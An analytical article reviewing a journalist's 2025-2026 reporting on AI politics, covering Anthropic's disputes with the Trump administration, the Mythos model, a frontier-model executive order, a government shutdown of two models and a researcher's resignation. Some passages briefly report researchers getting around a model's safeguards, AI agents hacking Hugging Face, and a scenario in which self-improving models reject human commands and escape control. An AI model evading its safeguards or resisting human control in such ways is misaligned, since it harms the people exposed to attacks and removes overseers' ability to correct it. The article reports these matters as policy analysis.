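OpenAI's Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Journal's August 2025 story had correctly identified Leading the Future's backers and aims, but $100 million gave the industry less power over elections than the size of the sum suggested. The money may still affect legislation. Candidates who won safe seats with the network's help will vote on preemption in the next Congress, and Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left.

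## What did he report about Anthropic and government oversight of AI models?

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, during his first week back in office. The order had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and report on those with potential military uses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety measures. But in June 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Ramkumar's stories about Anthropic cover much of what happened in between.

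### Amodei and Sacks

In September 2025, Ramkumar and his colleague Berber Jin profiled Dario Amodei in *The AI CEO Fighting Trump Over the Future of Technology*. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over safety concerns and thinks AI could do enormous harm. According to a summary of the profile in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025), Amodei had criticized the moratorium on state AI laws as "too blunt" and wanted AI companies and the government to set up classified channels for discussing the risks of powerful models. The Journal also reported that he had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election.

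Sacks saw Anthropic as one of the "AI doomers" who use regulation to slow progress. The Journal's sources said he took the company's hiring of three Biden administration officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda. Amodei told the paper that Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with "woke" politics or opposition to them. The dispute was therefore partly about political loyalty, which makes the administration's later decisions about the company harder to interpret.

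On October 14, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). State law was also at issue, because Anthropic had endorsed a California safety bill after the moratorium failed, as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out.

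A week later, Amodei (2025) listed where he and the administration agreed in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and had supported his efforts to expand energy supply. Amodei also said he preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

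His main answer to Sacks was California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The law exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The exemption is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it wanted to burden its large rivals, since a company that already publishes such protocols gives up little when its competitors must do the same.

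### Mythos and the White House

Relations got much worse early in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and lawsuits followed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April, according to Fortune (2026).

That same month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and federal agencies scrambled to get it too, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

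In *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews reported that Vice President JD Vance was alarmed when he spoke by phone in April with the heads of the largest AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Vance said models like Mythos could be used to disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to handle such attacks. In Paris a year earlier, he had said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

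The White House then asked Anthropic to hold off on giving more companies access to Mythos, and put the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response. Officials were also considering an executive order that might set up formal government reviews of the most capable models. Some administration officials and congressional aides feared this was an overreaction and a reversal of Trump's AI policy. Others were frustrated that Cairncross had so much control. Sacks objected on his podcast, saying he did not consider Mythos an existential threat as long as people used such tools to strengthen their defenses.

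The reporters attribute Vance's words and the internal complaints to "people familiar with the matter". Other evidence supports their broader claim that Mythos had changed minds in the administration. CSIS reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model. The White House confirmed that it met with Amodei on April 17 and called the talks "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett compared the expected oversight process on television to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines.

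Hassett's comparison alarmed supporters of light regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Journal that drug-style approval of AI models would upend Trump's pro-growth policy. Brad Carson, whose political group has taken money from Anthropic, welcomed the shift as "a promising step in the right direction".

### The order Trump postponed

The draft order turned out to be much milder than drug approval. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and could then give officials and trusted partners access for up to 90 days before release so they could find and fix security flaws. The National Security Agency would lead the classified testing that set the threshold. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports, from a leaked copy, that the drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorized mandatory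 licensing. Most of the order concerned the government's own cyber defenses.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21 in front of technology executives, some of whom were already flying to Washington. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. In the Journal, Ramkumar reported Trump's public explanation, that he did not want to slow the United States in its race with China. Ramkumar also reported that the order was mainly meant to help institutions such as community hospitals and small banks that can't afford sophisticated defenses (summarized in PYMNTS's *President Trump Delays AI Executive Order Over Competitiveness Concerns*).

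Other newsrooms focused on who had stopped the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* quoted a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Axios also reported that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken with Trump in the day before the planned signing. Semafor credited the three men with persuading the White House by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office who wanted AI to advance quickly. OpenAI supported the order, according to one of Semafor's sources, so the industry was divided.

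These explanations overlap, but Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, which suggests that the objections to this particular draft mattered more than his general dislike of regulation. Semafor's account also complicates the Journal's picture of Vance, because some of his own staff apparently helped to stop the order even though his alarm in April had helped prompt it.

Critics of the draft had some reasonable concerns. A voluntary program can become compulsory, and 90 days is a long delay in a market where, as Chilson noted, companies had recently released six models in three months. A secret test would also give officials some power over which companies got early access to new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted these drawbacks, warning that without an agreed process, the White House would respond to a real AI threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order", and would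 probably overreach.

The order Trump signed on June 2 was largely the same, but he cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30. Politico called this a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because most major developers already let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

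### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 10 Amodei went further, calling for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates AI research. Two days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer.

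The Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the letter. He told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks and other serious harm. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also traced the crackdown to Jassy's call. But the call may have set off a confrontation that was already likely. The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had learned then that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained to Axios that Anthropic had never learned how to talk to the administration.

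Ramkumar discussed the shutdown in a June 16 PBS News Hour segment by Sy and Hudgins. He said it was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off. He said many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon findings considered this an overreaction because other models had similar abilities. Anthropic made the same argument. Dozens of researchers and technology workers said in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

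The government had released few details, so outsiders could not properly judge its case. The way it restricted access is easier to criticize. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called it "baffling" that officials would loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China while cutting off allies that were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might now hesitate to depend on American AI.

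Some critics blamed Amodei for the directive. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had caused it. Just Security reports that Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, agreed that Anthropic had invited heavy controls but still called the directive a significant escalation in the politicization of AI. However, Amodei had asked for tests that every developer would know about in advance, not a sudden order against one company.

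Ramkumar told PBS that many people were asking whether the dispute was about Anthropic or about all frontier models. He also connected the shutdown with the June 2 order, which had given national security and cybersecurity officials a larger role in examining models. That connection is weaker than he suggested, because the order set up voluntary reviews before release, while the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict models already on sale. His broader conclusion, that the hands-off approach was "sort of gone", is better supported. The administration still had few binding rules for AI, but it had shown that it would intervene without them, much as Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared.

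The shutdown was temporary. In November, Anthropic released successors to both models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, the Journal published Ramkumar's exclusive interview with Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon had spent a few years at OpenAI, where he helped train some of its most advanced models. He told Ramkumar that companies were racing to build AI systems that can improve themselves, and that these systems might escape human control and destroy humanity. "By the end of next year things could be out of control already," he said. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the interview.

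Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts earnest, but he concluded that no company could safely develop AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His experience inside the company supports his warning only in part, because the warning was about what competition would do later. He could report what his colleagues believed and how they talked about the future, but his claim about the end of 2027 is a forecast.

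Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, publicly said that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fear was therefore not limited to one departing employee, but Anthropic attracts people worried about AI, so agreement within the company is limited evidence that the fear is justified.

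Ramkumar explained the argument on PBS News Hour the next day. It starts with recursive self-improvement, in which a model trains itself and helps make other AI systems more powerful. People in the field say this could begin within a couple of years, and that what follows is very hard to predict. In some scenarios, models learn to reject human commands. If they could also direct drones or robots, they might decide they no longer needed people to achieve their objectives. Ramkumar called this the worst case and stressed that the people who describe it assign it a probability, not necessarily a high one. He was explaining their view and gave no probability of his own.

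He also relayed the regulatory-capture objection from Sacks and others, who add that frightening claims help companies like Anthropic promote their models and raise money. Ramkumar said Coxon's resignation was a counterargument because Coxon no longer had anything to gain. That is mostly right. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. The slowdown he asked for could reduce the value of that equity, so it is a poor explanation for his warning. His departure is weaker evidence about the motives of executives who stay and make similar claims.

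Ramkumar then gave his own view that the risks were "becoming undeniable", even to people who dismiss Coxon as a doomer. His main example was an attack in which hundreds of AI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is strong evidence that AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous, but weaker evidence for a risk of human extinction, which requires several further steps. A person could accept the first danger and doubt the second, as Sacks roughly did in May when he urged people to use AI to strengthen their security but rejected talk of an existential threat.

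Ramkumar thought the United States was moving toward more government review of models before release, even if companies took part voluntarily, but he saw little agreement in Congress on what binding rules should contain. He called a globally coordinated slowdown "a long shot right now", since it would need an agreement between the United States and China. He left room for that judgment to change, adding that the technology was moving very fast. The idea had support within the industry, where Amodei, Coxon and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among more than 1,000 researchers who had signed a statement urging governments to prepare a way of slowing AI development if it became necessary.

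### The White House accord

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. (The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

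The accord fits Ramkumar's expectation of more voluntary oversight. It also partly answers the question he raised in June, since its commitments also apply to Anthropic's main rivals. Meta and SpaceX are taking part even though their leaders, Zuckerberg and Musk, reportedly helped stop the May order. It is unclear how much the auditors will be able to check, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
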